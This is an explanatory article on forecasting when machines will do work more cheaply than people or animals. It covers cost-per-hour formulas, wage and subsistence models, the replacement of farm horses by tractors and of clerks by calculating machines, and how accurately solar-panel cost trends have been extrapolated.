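# Forecasts of when machines will cost less than biological labour and bodies

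## What it means for a machine to be cheaper than a living worker or body

Economists, roboticists and AI researchers have long tried to forecast when machines will do the work of people and animals at lower cost. Their published dates range from the 1980s to 2300 and beyond, partly because they disagree about how fast technology improves and partly because they are answering different questions. Some well-known dates concern only capability. For example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has used 2300 in talks as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, without saying what it would cost.

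Forecasts that do concern cost often run three questions together:

- When will a machine do one particular task for less than the wage of the person who does it now?
- When will machines do every task for less than people?
- When will a machine body cost less to build and run than a living body costs to grow and feed?

A calculator already does arithmetic for less than any clerk, but that is little evidence of when machines will do everything else. Automating some tasks also affects wages differently from automating all of them. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models work as a set of tasks of varying complexity. While automation stays below a threshold, labour remains scarce relative to capital and wages stay high. Wages can suffer before the last task is automated, but once it is, they drop abruptly in the model to the point where labour and capital earn the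 same effective return. The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar pattern in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Computers first take the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, which makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Later they do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

### The cost of an hour's work

Cost parity is the point at which a machine does a given amount of work for the same cost as a living worker or animal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that private employers in the US spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, $32.82 on pay and $14.07 on benefits. Part-time workers in leisure and hospitality cost $17.21 per hour, so a machine could cost less than the average worker and still cost more than twice as much as these part-time workers.

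The machine's side takes more work. Its cost per human-equivalent hour is:

> (yearly capital charge ÷ hours used + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ output relative to a person

The yearly capital charge is what the owner would have to set aside each year to cover the machine's loss of value and the interest on the money tied up in it. Hours used are the hours the machine actually works in a year. Maintenance, energy and supervision are costs per hour of use. Supervision covers the people who drive, watch or rescue the machine. Output relative to a person is 1 if the machine does as much acceptable work in an hour as a person does, and 0.5 if it does half as much.

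Farm advisers make nearly the same calculation for tractors. In Iowa State University Extension's *Estimating Farm Machinery Costs*, a farmer buys a tractor for $180,000, keeps it for 15 years and sells it for $46,000. At 5% interest after inflation, the capital charge is $15,164 a year, and insurance and housing add $1,130. The tractor works 400 hours a year, so ownership costs $40.74 an hour. Repairs add $8.33, fuel and lubricant $30.97 and the driver $16.50, for a total of $96.54. To get the cost per acre, the farmer adds the hourly cost of any plough and divides by the acres covered in an hour. Ownership is the largest item because the tractor stands idle for about 95% of the year.

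The next example is a robot with invented prices. It costs $60,000, lasts five years and has no resale value, so at 5% interest its capital charge is $13,860 a year. It works 2,000 hours a year and needs $2 of maintenance and 20 cents of electricity an hour. One person at $46.89 an hour looks after ten robots. The robot's assumed output is 40% of a person's, the middle of the 30–50% range that Deloitte's *the world of humanoids* gives for current humanoid robots.

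| Case | Cost per hour of use | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $14 | $35 |
| Robot works only 500 hours a year | $35 | $87 |
| One supervisor for every two robots | $33 | $81 |
| Purchase price halves | $10 | $26 |
| Output equals a person's | $14 | $14 |

Halving the price of the robot cuts the final figure by only a quarter, while idle time or close supervision more than doubles it. A forecast that extrapolates only hardware prices can therefore be badly wrong. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* likewise ties the hourly cost of robots in real deployments to how much of the time they have work, how continuous their tasks are and how reliably they run, all of which still vary.

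The capital charge also includes the value a machine is expected to lose as cheaper successors appear. In Hanson's model, a computer must earn each year its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. With 5% interest and prices that halve every two years, this is about 40% of the purchase price. Rapid price falls therefore bring cost parity closer but make any machine bought today more expensive to own.

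### Wages and subsistence cost

A wage is a price, and it can fall. In a competitive market it settles near the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker adds. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article by the researcher Matthew Barnett, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

> Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour and K capital. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. The wage is the rate at which output rises with labour, or a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Better technology raises the wage, but since a is below 1, adding labour lowers it if nothing else changes. A machine that can do any job a person can do counts as added labour. If a is 0.6, ten times as much labour with the same capital cuts the wage by 60%. Ten times as much capital would restore it if a and b add up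 to exactly 1. If production also needs something that investment cannot expand, such as land, a and b add up to less than 1, and the wage falls even when labour and capital grow by the same proportion.

Subsistence cost is the least it costs to keep a worker or animal alive and able to work. The economic historian Robert Allen, summarising his paper on absolute poverty for Microeconomic Insights, calculates it by starting with the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough calories, protein, fat and key vitamins and minerals. He then adds clothing and fuel, scaled to the climate using the budgets of industrial workers in St Petersburg in 1907–08 and Bombay in 1921–22, and the rent on three square metres of poor housing. The total approaches $4 a day at 2011 prices in the United States, Britain and France. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) puts the international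 poverty line, which is drawn for poorer countries, at $3.00 a day.

Spread over an eight-hour working day, $4 is 50 cents an hour. Inflation since 2011, days off and children to feed all raise that figure, but it stays less than a tenth of $46.89. A machine can therefore undercut the going wage long before it undercuts the least a person could live on. In between, workers can in principle keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

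In an economy with only human workers, the cost of subsistence sets a floor under wages. If pay drops below it, workers starve, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. Malthus, Ricardo and Marx thought wages would stay near that level. Machines that fully substitute for people would prevent this recovery, because more machines could replace the missing workers. According to Epoch AI's article, the floor under the price of labour then becomes the cost of running the machine. Hanson likewise concludes that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines cost less to run.

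### Why being worse at everything does not end employment

Many economists argue that people will still find work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would. Someone can be worse than a machine at every task and still have a comparative advantage in one.

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a numerical example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). One unit of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the human sees the patient, which produces $2,200 in total.

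The example depends on computing being scarce. Suppose instead that it becomes plentiful, and the next unit earns only $10 in its best remaining use. The human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as the AI doctor, so anyone can buy the equivalent of the human's hour for $2 of computing, and no patient has a reason to pay the human more. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, and may still have patients, but $2 an hour is too little to cover food.

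Smith replies that the value of computing in other uses won't fall like this, because a richer society keeps finding more to do with it. Smith adds that the argument holds only if some limit, such as a shortage of chips, applies to AI and not to people. A shortage of energy or land wouldn't meet this condition, because people need them too, and the owners of AI could bid up their price until people cannot afford to eat.

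The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a more exact result in *We Won't be Missed*. Once machines can do all work and computing is abundant, a worker's pay approaches a limit no higher than the value of the computing needed to replicate that worker's work. In this model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, even as labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Barnett expects wages to fall in the long run, largely because of a different assumption about fixed inputs. Restrepo lets computing grow without limit and has no fixed input holding back production, so a unit of computing keeps its value. Barnett assumes a fixed supply of land and energy in the long run, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Restrepo's assumption may be good enough for a few decades, but it is hard to see how some input would not run short over centuries.

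Wages below subsistence would not necessarily cause starvation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, point out that people also have income from investments, and they expect living standards to rise while wages collapse. Investment income would help only people who own assets or receive support from those who do.

### A body that runs on 80 to 100 watts

The human body uses little power, which makes it a demanding standard for machines. An adult at rest uses roughly 80 to 100 watts, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts metabolism at 95 watts, including 20 for the brain, and the daily average with movement and labour at about 130. The bare-minimum diet used in Our World in Data's *Daily cost of a calorie sufficient diet* (2025) supplies somewhat less, at 2,330 kilocalories a day, or 113 watts.

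The body uses energy whether or not it is working. At 100 watts, it uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 300 watt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour shift. A machine that worked at a person's pace and switched off after the shift could therefore draw 300 watts while working and use the same energy as a resting body. If it worked at half that pace, it could draw only 150 watts.

A machine that uses as much energy as a body does not necessarily cost the same. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, 2.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity costs 36 cents. Food makes up 24% of Allen's subsistence budget in the rich countries, or a little under a dollar a day, and housing makes up 53%. A full comparison also includes the machine's purchase price and the years of food and care a person needs before doing any paid work. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) suggests that energy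 could decide between humans and machines in undemanding jobs. It adds that bodies have the advantage of consisting of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines use materials that are being depleted.

### Feasibility, cost parity and adoption

A machine may be able to do a job but still cost more than a worker, and even a cheaper machine may not be adopted. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to replicate any work people do, given enough computing. Even then, an AI therapist might need so much computing to make up for the missing human touch that a person would remain the better use of resources. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures or robot prices can help estimate when a machine reaches cost parity with a worker, but adoption also depends on other factors. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, treats the work machines could replace as an upper limit, and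 the share they actually replace as a choice that depends on cost, profit and obstacles to adoption.

Forecasts differ in whether their dates account for cost and adoption. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply" than people, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Its dates therefore estimate when machines could do the work at lower cost, not when they will be used for it.

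### How a gap becomes a date

Most calculated dates depend on only two numbers, the current cost gap between machine and worker and the rate at which the machine's cost falls. Suppose a machine costs 100 times as much as a person for the same work, and its cost halves every three years. Closing the gap takes 6.6 halvings, or about 20 years. If the halving time could be anywhere from two to five years, closing it takes 13 to 33 years. If the estimate of the gap is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about ten years at the three-year rate. The choice of target cost matters just as much. A machine that has just matched the average American worker at $46.89 an hour needs five or six more halvings to reach a dollar an hour, which takes about 17 years at the same rate.

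A cost calculation can give a date only for what it measures. Hanson noted that trends in computer prices pointed to cheap hardware as powerful as a human brain by around 2025, but this gave a date for machine intelligence only if hardware was the limiting factor, as some people thought. Where nobody can measure the gap between machines and humans, forecasters rely on judgement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fitted probability curves to the answers of 1,714 respondents and reported the year at which the combined curve reached 50%.

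That year is the median forecast, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125, which leaves a 1 in 3 chance that it happens later or never. A straight line between those points puts the median near 2085. Someone certain that wages would collapse between 2080 and 2090 could report the same median. Medians can also depend on conditions that people leave out when they quote them. The survey, for example, asked its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

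## Horses and human calculators: two cases where machines became cheaper

Tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms between about 1910 and 1960. Over a longer period, calculators and then computers took over arithmetic that clerks had done by hand. Economists have good cost records for both changes that show how long it took, after the first working machine, for machines to become cheaper at some tasks and then at most.

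### The decline of the farm horse

The number of horses on American farms nearly doubled between 1880 and 1910, from 10.4 million to 19.8 million, so no one could have predicted the later decline from that trend. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the combined number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. It then fell to about 14.5 million in 1940, under 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960.

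Olmstead and Rhode also estimate the pulling power available on farms. Their figures come to roughly one horsepower per working animal, so the second column of the table is also a rough count of working animals.

| Year | Animal power (million hp) | Tractor power (million hp) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
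| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 13.5% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23.1% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 46.9% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72.3% (1959) |

The date when tractors replaced horses depends on the measure. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules until 1954, as Oppold (2025) notes, but they supplied most of the power before 1940. By the mid-1920s, animals already made up only 15–30% of the new power capacity that farmers added in most years. A forecast of the changeover could therefore be right on one measure and about 30 years off on another.

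### What a horse cost and what a tractor cost

A horse's purchase price was a small part of its cost. A mature farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year, and it ate whether or not it worked. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draft animals consumed the output of about 22% of harvested US cropland. The cropland that fed horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, peaked at 93 million acres in 1915 and fell to 5 million by 1960. Farm animals also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910.

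Horses needed a lot of labour too. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that by 1944 tractors saved 940 million hours of field work a year compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. Olmstead and Rhode put the total saving by 1960 at no less than 3.44 billion hours, the work of about 1.7 million people, which was equal to 24% of everyone still working on farms.

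Tractor owners paid mainly for fuel, repairs and the machine itself. In 1955 farmers spent $1.1 billion on tractor fuel and lubricants, $0.7 billion on purchases net of trade-ins and $0.4 billion on repairs, together about 6% of their production and living expenses. Purchase prices had fallen early. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, from $625 to $395. Tractors also lasted longer over time. Olmstead and Rhode assume that a tractor lost 15.8% of its value a year in 1910 and 5.6% in 1960. At 5% interest, the slower depreciation alone roughly halves the yearly cost of depreciation and interest on a tractor of a given price.

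Even so, most studies have found that horses and tractors cost about the same for decades. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this to falling horse prices. Breeders could not quickly reduce the number of horses, so horses got cheaper as tractors did. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed, which lowered crop prices and made the remaining horses cheaper to keep. Forecasts that divide a cost gap by a rate of improvement usually leave out such effects, because they hold the cost of animal or human labour fixed.

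The price of horses could not fall indefinitely. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising a colt, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When it is below 1, breeding loses money. They find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the total stock by about 7–9%. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as a decade earlier. Existing horses kept working, because they could compete with tractors at prices too low to cover the cost of raising new ones. Their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

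### Why replacement took decades

Early tractors could do only part of a farm's work. According to a 1922 study cited in Gross (2017), *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, a standard tractor could do 77% of field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn, because it sat too low to pass through a growing crop without destroying it. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining tasks, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without one. Buying a tractor would therefore have replaced almost no horses, however cheaply it ploughed.

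The manufacturer International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, which it began selling commercially in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, had adjustable wheels and could power the implements it towed. In 1921 the company's executives had voted to stop funding the project, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept it going. Gross finds that tractors spread fastest in wheat counties in the late 1920s and in corn counties in the 1930s. He estimates that tractor adoption across the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930 if corn regions had adopted the early models as quickly as wheat regions did.

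Other improvements let tractors take over the remaining tasks. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, let tractors haul loads on roads and between fields. Within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses, though many still kept them.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, ask whether farmers were slow to adopt tractors or waited until tractors were profitable. In their model, farmers face no credit limits, ignorance or other obstacles, and each year they choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land at that year's prices. Manuelli and Seshadri adjust tractor prices for quality by estimating how much buyers paid for each model's features. Their quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the real price of the average tractor rose only modestly.

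Their explanation also depends on farm wages. After inflation, wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labour than working with tractors, so farmers had less reason to replace horses when wages were low. The model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers. With wages held at their 1910 level, it produces about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, the shortfall is severe in every decade.

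This is good evidence that slow adoption need not mean farmers were irrational, but the close fit makes the model look slightly better than it is. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity each year to match farm output. Only the path between those two years tests the model, and in it horses disappear too fast after 1940. The model also uses a single national measure of tractor quality, which hides the difference between wheat and corn that Gross documents.

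Manuelli and Seshadri also disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about horse prices. When they hold the price of a horse at its 1910 level, tractor adoption hardly changes, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. This explanation seems right for the purchase price, but it is a weaker response to the argument about feed, which was the larger expense and which tractors also made cheaper.

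Farm size made a smaller difference. Large farms bought more tractors, but tractor owners also enlarged their farms, and Olmstead and Rhode use state data from 1920 to 1959 to separate the two effects. They measure adoption as the logarithm of the ratio of farms with tractors to farms without. Growth in cropland per farm explains about 8% of the rise in this measure, and the fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explains another 22%. Most of the rest appears as a general change over time, which would include better tractors and wider knowledge of them. Small farms could also hire a neighbour's tractor, since 40% or more of tractors were used for some paid work for other farms between 1915 and 1922.

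### Forecasts made at the time

Just after the First World War, most people could not imagine a modern economy without an important role for working horses, according to *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* in Small Farmer's Journal. This view was understandable when fewer than 4% of farms had tractors, but it proved wrong within about 25 years.

By the mid-1920s, USDA officials were warning of a shortage of work animals. In its 1931 yearbook, the department calculated that breeders were producing only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the stock. The officials were right that the number of animals would fall but wrong to assume that farmers would need to replace them. Total farm power rose by 40% during the 1930s while animal power shrank.

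The 1922 judgement that a tractor did not pay on a corn farm was probably correct, but it was out of date three years later. Another writer that year called a tractor that could do every job the logical solution, which was a good forecast but gave no date. Horse breeders did best, cutting back sharply in the late 1910s and early 1920s, when tractors still supplied only about a tenth of farm power. But their question was easier, because they had to predict the price of a horse only a few years ahead, and falling prices were already a strong clue.

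### The cost of a calculation

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the best long record for arithmetic in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collects data on 253 devices and measures how much standard calculation each could do in a second. He sets hand calculation equal to 1, which is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80.

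No single test covers everything from a clerk to a modern computer, so Nordhaus links several. For early machines he mainly uses the time they took to add. For later ones he uses broader measures, including a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

> computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator measures how much information each operation handles. Word length is the number of binary digits the machine processes at once. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for each multiplication. For a person who takes 7 seconds to add and 80 seconds to multiply, that average is about 16 seconds. For recent computers, Nordhaus uses standard test programs instead.

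Nordhaus calculates the cost of machine computation much as one would for a robot or a tractor. He spreads the price of a machine over 2,000 hours of use a year, with 10% interest and 10% depreciation, and adds operating costs. The cost of hand calculation is the clerk's wage. A clerk who computes one unit a second takes 278 hours to compute a million. Nordhaus puts the cost of a million units at $458 in 2006 prices, which implies a wage of about $1.65 an hour. The table gives his median for the devices in each period.

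| Period | Computing power (hand = 1) | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) | Same cost in hours of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 | 278 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 | 53 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 | 31 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | $26 | 3.2 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | $0.034 | 0.0027 |
| 1980s | 150 million | $0.000047 | 0.00003 |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | $0.00000000014 | 0.000000000008 |

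On these figures, machines became cheaper than unaided clerks in the late 19th century. In a 1909 test, a clerk on $8 a week took nine minutes to add a long column of numbers by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine. The machine's manufacturer, Burroughs, ran the test, so the result may overstate the machine's advantage.

Whether such a machine paid for itself depended on how much adding an office did. An office with six clerks who did nothing but add could replace five of them and save about $2,000 a year. At Nordhaus's rates for interest and depreciation, that saving would justify paying up to $10,000 for the machine, leaving aside repairs. A clerk who spent only an hour a day on addition would save 50 minutes a day, worth about $42 a year, which would justify a price of about $208. Sales grew quickly once machines were good enough. Manufacturers made about 6,700 in the 1890s,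 120,000 in the 1900s and 780,000 in the 1910s.

Skilled abacus users could still compete with electric calculators in 1946. In a contest in Tokyo that year, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while an expert US Army operator with an electric calculator took 120. The champion won four of the five events. But Nordhaus estimates that someone with the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence was only about 10% faster than a person working by hand.

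By then electronic computers were about to make the contest irrelevant. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to about 1944. After 1945 the cost of computing halved roughly every 18 months, and by 2006 it was about 7 trillion times lower than the cost of calculating by hand. Relative to wages, which had risen, it was 73 trillion times lower. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

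Linking so many different tests could have introduced large errors, so Nordhaus ran a simple check. He had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications and compared its speed with a person's. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as the person by this measure, against 410 billion on the linked index. The early figures are less reliable. Estimates for some machines from before 1945 differ by a factor of three, and costs fell so slowly at the time that this is enough to move the date when machines matched clerks on cost by decades.

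### How long each stage took

The table below compares the two cases. The dates for cost parity are approximate because they depend on how much work the owner had for the machine.

| Stage | Farm power | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| First working machine | Steam tractor about 1870, kerosene about 1890 | Pascal's calculator, 1642 |
| Cheaper for some tasks | Grain farming, late 1910s and 1920s | Long columns of addition, about 1890–1910 |
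| Cheaper for most tasks | 1930s to early 1940s | Electronic computers, 1940s and 1950s |
| Living competitor nearly gone | About 1960 | No clear date |

Tractors reached cost parity with horses on some farm tasks about 30 years after the kerosene tractor appeared, while calculating machines took about 250 years to reach parity with human calculators on some arithmetic. The date of the first working machine is therefore a poor guide to when machines will be cheaper. The next stage varied less. Parity spread from some tasks to most in about 20 years on farms and about 50 in calculation. Two cases are too few to generalise from.

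It is harder to say when machines replaced clerks than when they replaced horses as a source of farm power. Nordhaus measures the cost of calculation, not the number of jobs. Adding machines also needed operators, so at first they replaced pencils and some clerks, and made the remaining clerks far more productive. Nordhaus also estimates how much machine computing there was for each hour that Americans worked. It was equal to a thousandth of a person calculating by hand in 1900, about one person by the middle of the century, and about a trillion people by 2005.

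### Are workers like horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that human labour would lose its place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming. He gave no date. He was already worried about job losses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he noted that a million long-distance calls had needed several thousand telephone operators around 1949 and only several hundred a decade later.

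Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) compares Leontief's prediction with what happened. Leontief was writing when US unemployment was above 10% and expected technology to push it higher, but it fell to 5.5% or lower in several later periods. Inequality did rise, as he had also feared. Three decades without mass unemployment are evidence against his prediction, but they don't settle the matter because he was talking about the long run.

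The comparison between horses and workers is strongest on cost. Leontief pointed out that a farmer could not keep horses competitive by feeding them fewer oats. The tractor evidence supports this, since the price of a horse fell by more than half but farmers still had to feed it and look after it. Workers would face the same problem if machines could do their work for less than the cost of subsistence. The case of horses is also a reason to be careful with long records of rising demand, because demand for horses had such a record in 1910.

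The largest difference between horses and people is that people can do other kinds of work. Farming is a useful test because tractors displaced both horses and farm workers. Farm horses were kept to pull things, and there was little else they could do once machines pulled more cheaply. Displaced farm workers could move into factories and services, and White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* counts millions who did. A machine that could do every job more cheaply would remove this advantage, but neither the tractor nor the calculator came close to that.

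The supply of workers also adjusts differently from the supply of horses. Breeders responded to falling prices by producing fewer horses, which limited how far the price could fall. People deciding how many children to have don't compare future wages with the cost of raising a child as directly. If demand for human labour fell as it did for horses, the number of workers would probably adjust much more slowly, so more of the adjustment would come through lower wages.

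Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than 50 years earlier and perhaps earned less in wages, but lived much better on the return from their land and equipment. Conversable Economist objects that this example leaves out the family's neighbours. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% in the early 1930s to 2–3% in 1982, so most farm families did not stay to earn that return.

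Leontief pointed out the last difference, that "horses don't vote". Voters can demand a share of the income from machines, as he recommended, or restrict how employers use machines. Either could change what happens to workers after cost parity, and restrictions could delay adoption for years.

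## Solar panels: how well past cost trends predict future costs

Forecasts that divide a cost gap by a rate of improvement work only if the rate continues. Solar panels are a good test of whether it does because their price has a simple unit, dollars per watt of output in full sun, and the record goes back to the 1950s. Many published forecasts of solar costs have also reached their target dates, so they can be checked against actual costs.

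Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of solar panels at $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to 82 cents. By contrast, electricity from new American nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive, and coal costs about the same as in 1890, after adjusting for inflation.

### Two ways to extend a cost trend

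The simpler method assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Forecasters often call this Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip:

> cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Farmer and Lafond estimate μ, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, at −0.10 for solar modules, which means cost falls by about 9.5% a year. At that rate, a module that costs $1.00 a watt today would cost 37 cents a watt after 10 years and 14 cents after 20.

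The experience curve, or Wright's law, ties cost to production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes:

> cost = cost today × (total production to date ÷ total production up to today)^ω

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω at −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of total production therefore cuts cost by 23%, since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77. A module that costs $1.00 a watt would cost 77 cents after one doubling, 59 cents after two and 45 cents after three. Three doublings take 6 years if total production doubles every 2 years and 30 years if it doubles every 10, so predicting when modules will reach a given cost also requires a forecast of production.

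### Which method predicts better

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 10 to 39 years of data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For every possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the data available up to that year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. This procedure, called hindcasting or backtesting, is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record.

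The experience curve did best, and the constant yearly rate did almost as well. A formula that used only annual production did worse over short horizons, which suggests that economies of scale are not the whole explanation. A formula that combined time and total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas, so forecast accuracy depends much more on the technology than on which of the leading formulas is used.

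The two best formulas performed similarly because total production usually grew at a steady percentage rate. If the logarithm of total production rises by r a year, the experience curve implies that the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r. For solar modules, r was about 0.32 and ω was −0.38, which gives a yearly change of −0.12, almost exactly what Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The formulas would disagree if growth slowed. If r halved to 0.16, the experience curve would predict that costs fall by about 6% a year, while the constant-rate formula would still predict more than 11%.

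Lafond and colleagues ran their own test on 51 products and again found only a slight advantage for the experience curve. Even that advantage may be overstated, because they used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond measured how far the constant-rate method's forecasts were from actual costs. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they estimated the trend from only five yearly changes in cost and forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the exercise. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

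Their model treats each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a fixed trend plus a random shock. Forecasts then go wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up over time, which contributes an amount proportional to the horizon. The estimate of the trend is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, so its square grows with the square of the horizon. Together they give:

> expected squared error in log cost = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

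K is the typical size of the yearly shocks (their standard deviation), τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Because K is itself an estimate, the squared error relative to the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 but only about 1.07 when m is 30, so the example below leaves it out.

For solar modules, K is about 0.15. Suppose a forecaster has data on 30 yearly cost changes and looks 10 years ahead. The term in brackets is then 10 + 100/30, or 13.3. Its square root is 3.65, which multiplied by 0.15 gives an error of 0.55 in log cost. Since e^0.55 is about 1.7, the actual cost should be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time (the one-sigma range).

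The table repeats the calculation for longer horizons. The last column converts the cost range into dates, assuming a trend of −0.10 a year. For each horizon, it gives the years in which the bottom and top of the one-sigma range reach the trend's cost at that horizon.

| Horizon | One-sigma error in cost | Same, with correlated shocks | Share of squared error due to the trend estimate | One-sigma range for the date |
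|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 | 25% | 6 to 18 years |
| 50 years | factor of 5.7 | factor of 10.7 | 63% | 36 to 74 years |
| 270 years | factor of 2,400 | factor of 43,000 | 90% | 210 to 380 years |

The column for correlated shocks is there because actual squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that shocks partly carry over, so an unusually good year for costs tends to precede another good one. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, but one value worked at almost every horizon up to 20 years, which is reasonably strong support for the adjusted formula over that range.

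Rodney Brooks's date of 2300 is about 270 years away, although it is for human-level capability and did not come from a cost curve. In a cost forecast that far ahead, almost all of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend. Thirty years of data establish solar's rate of improvement only to within about 2.7 percentage points a year. Over 270 years, an error of that size changes the predicted cost by a factor of about 1,600.

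The range of dates looks less extreme, because costs falling steadily by 9.5% a year drop by a factor of 2,400 in 78 years. With correlated shocks, the range widens to about 190 to 440 years. But both ranges assume that one trend lasts nine times as long as the record used to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond's main test stopped at 20 years, and their longest record allowed a check only up to 73 years. The formula therefore gives something like a minimum error for a date centuries away, since it leaves out the chance that the trend ends.

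### How forecasts of solar costs turned out

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules, made with data up to 2013, imply a price of about 30 cents a watt in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual figure at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars. Adjusting for inflation would lower the actual figure slightly but leave it comfortably within the one-sigma range. This is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but it is only one forecast for one technology.

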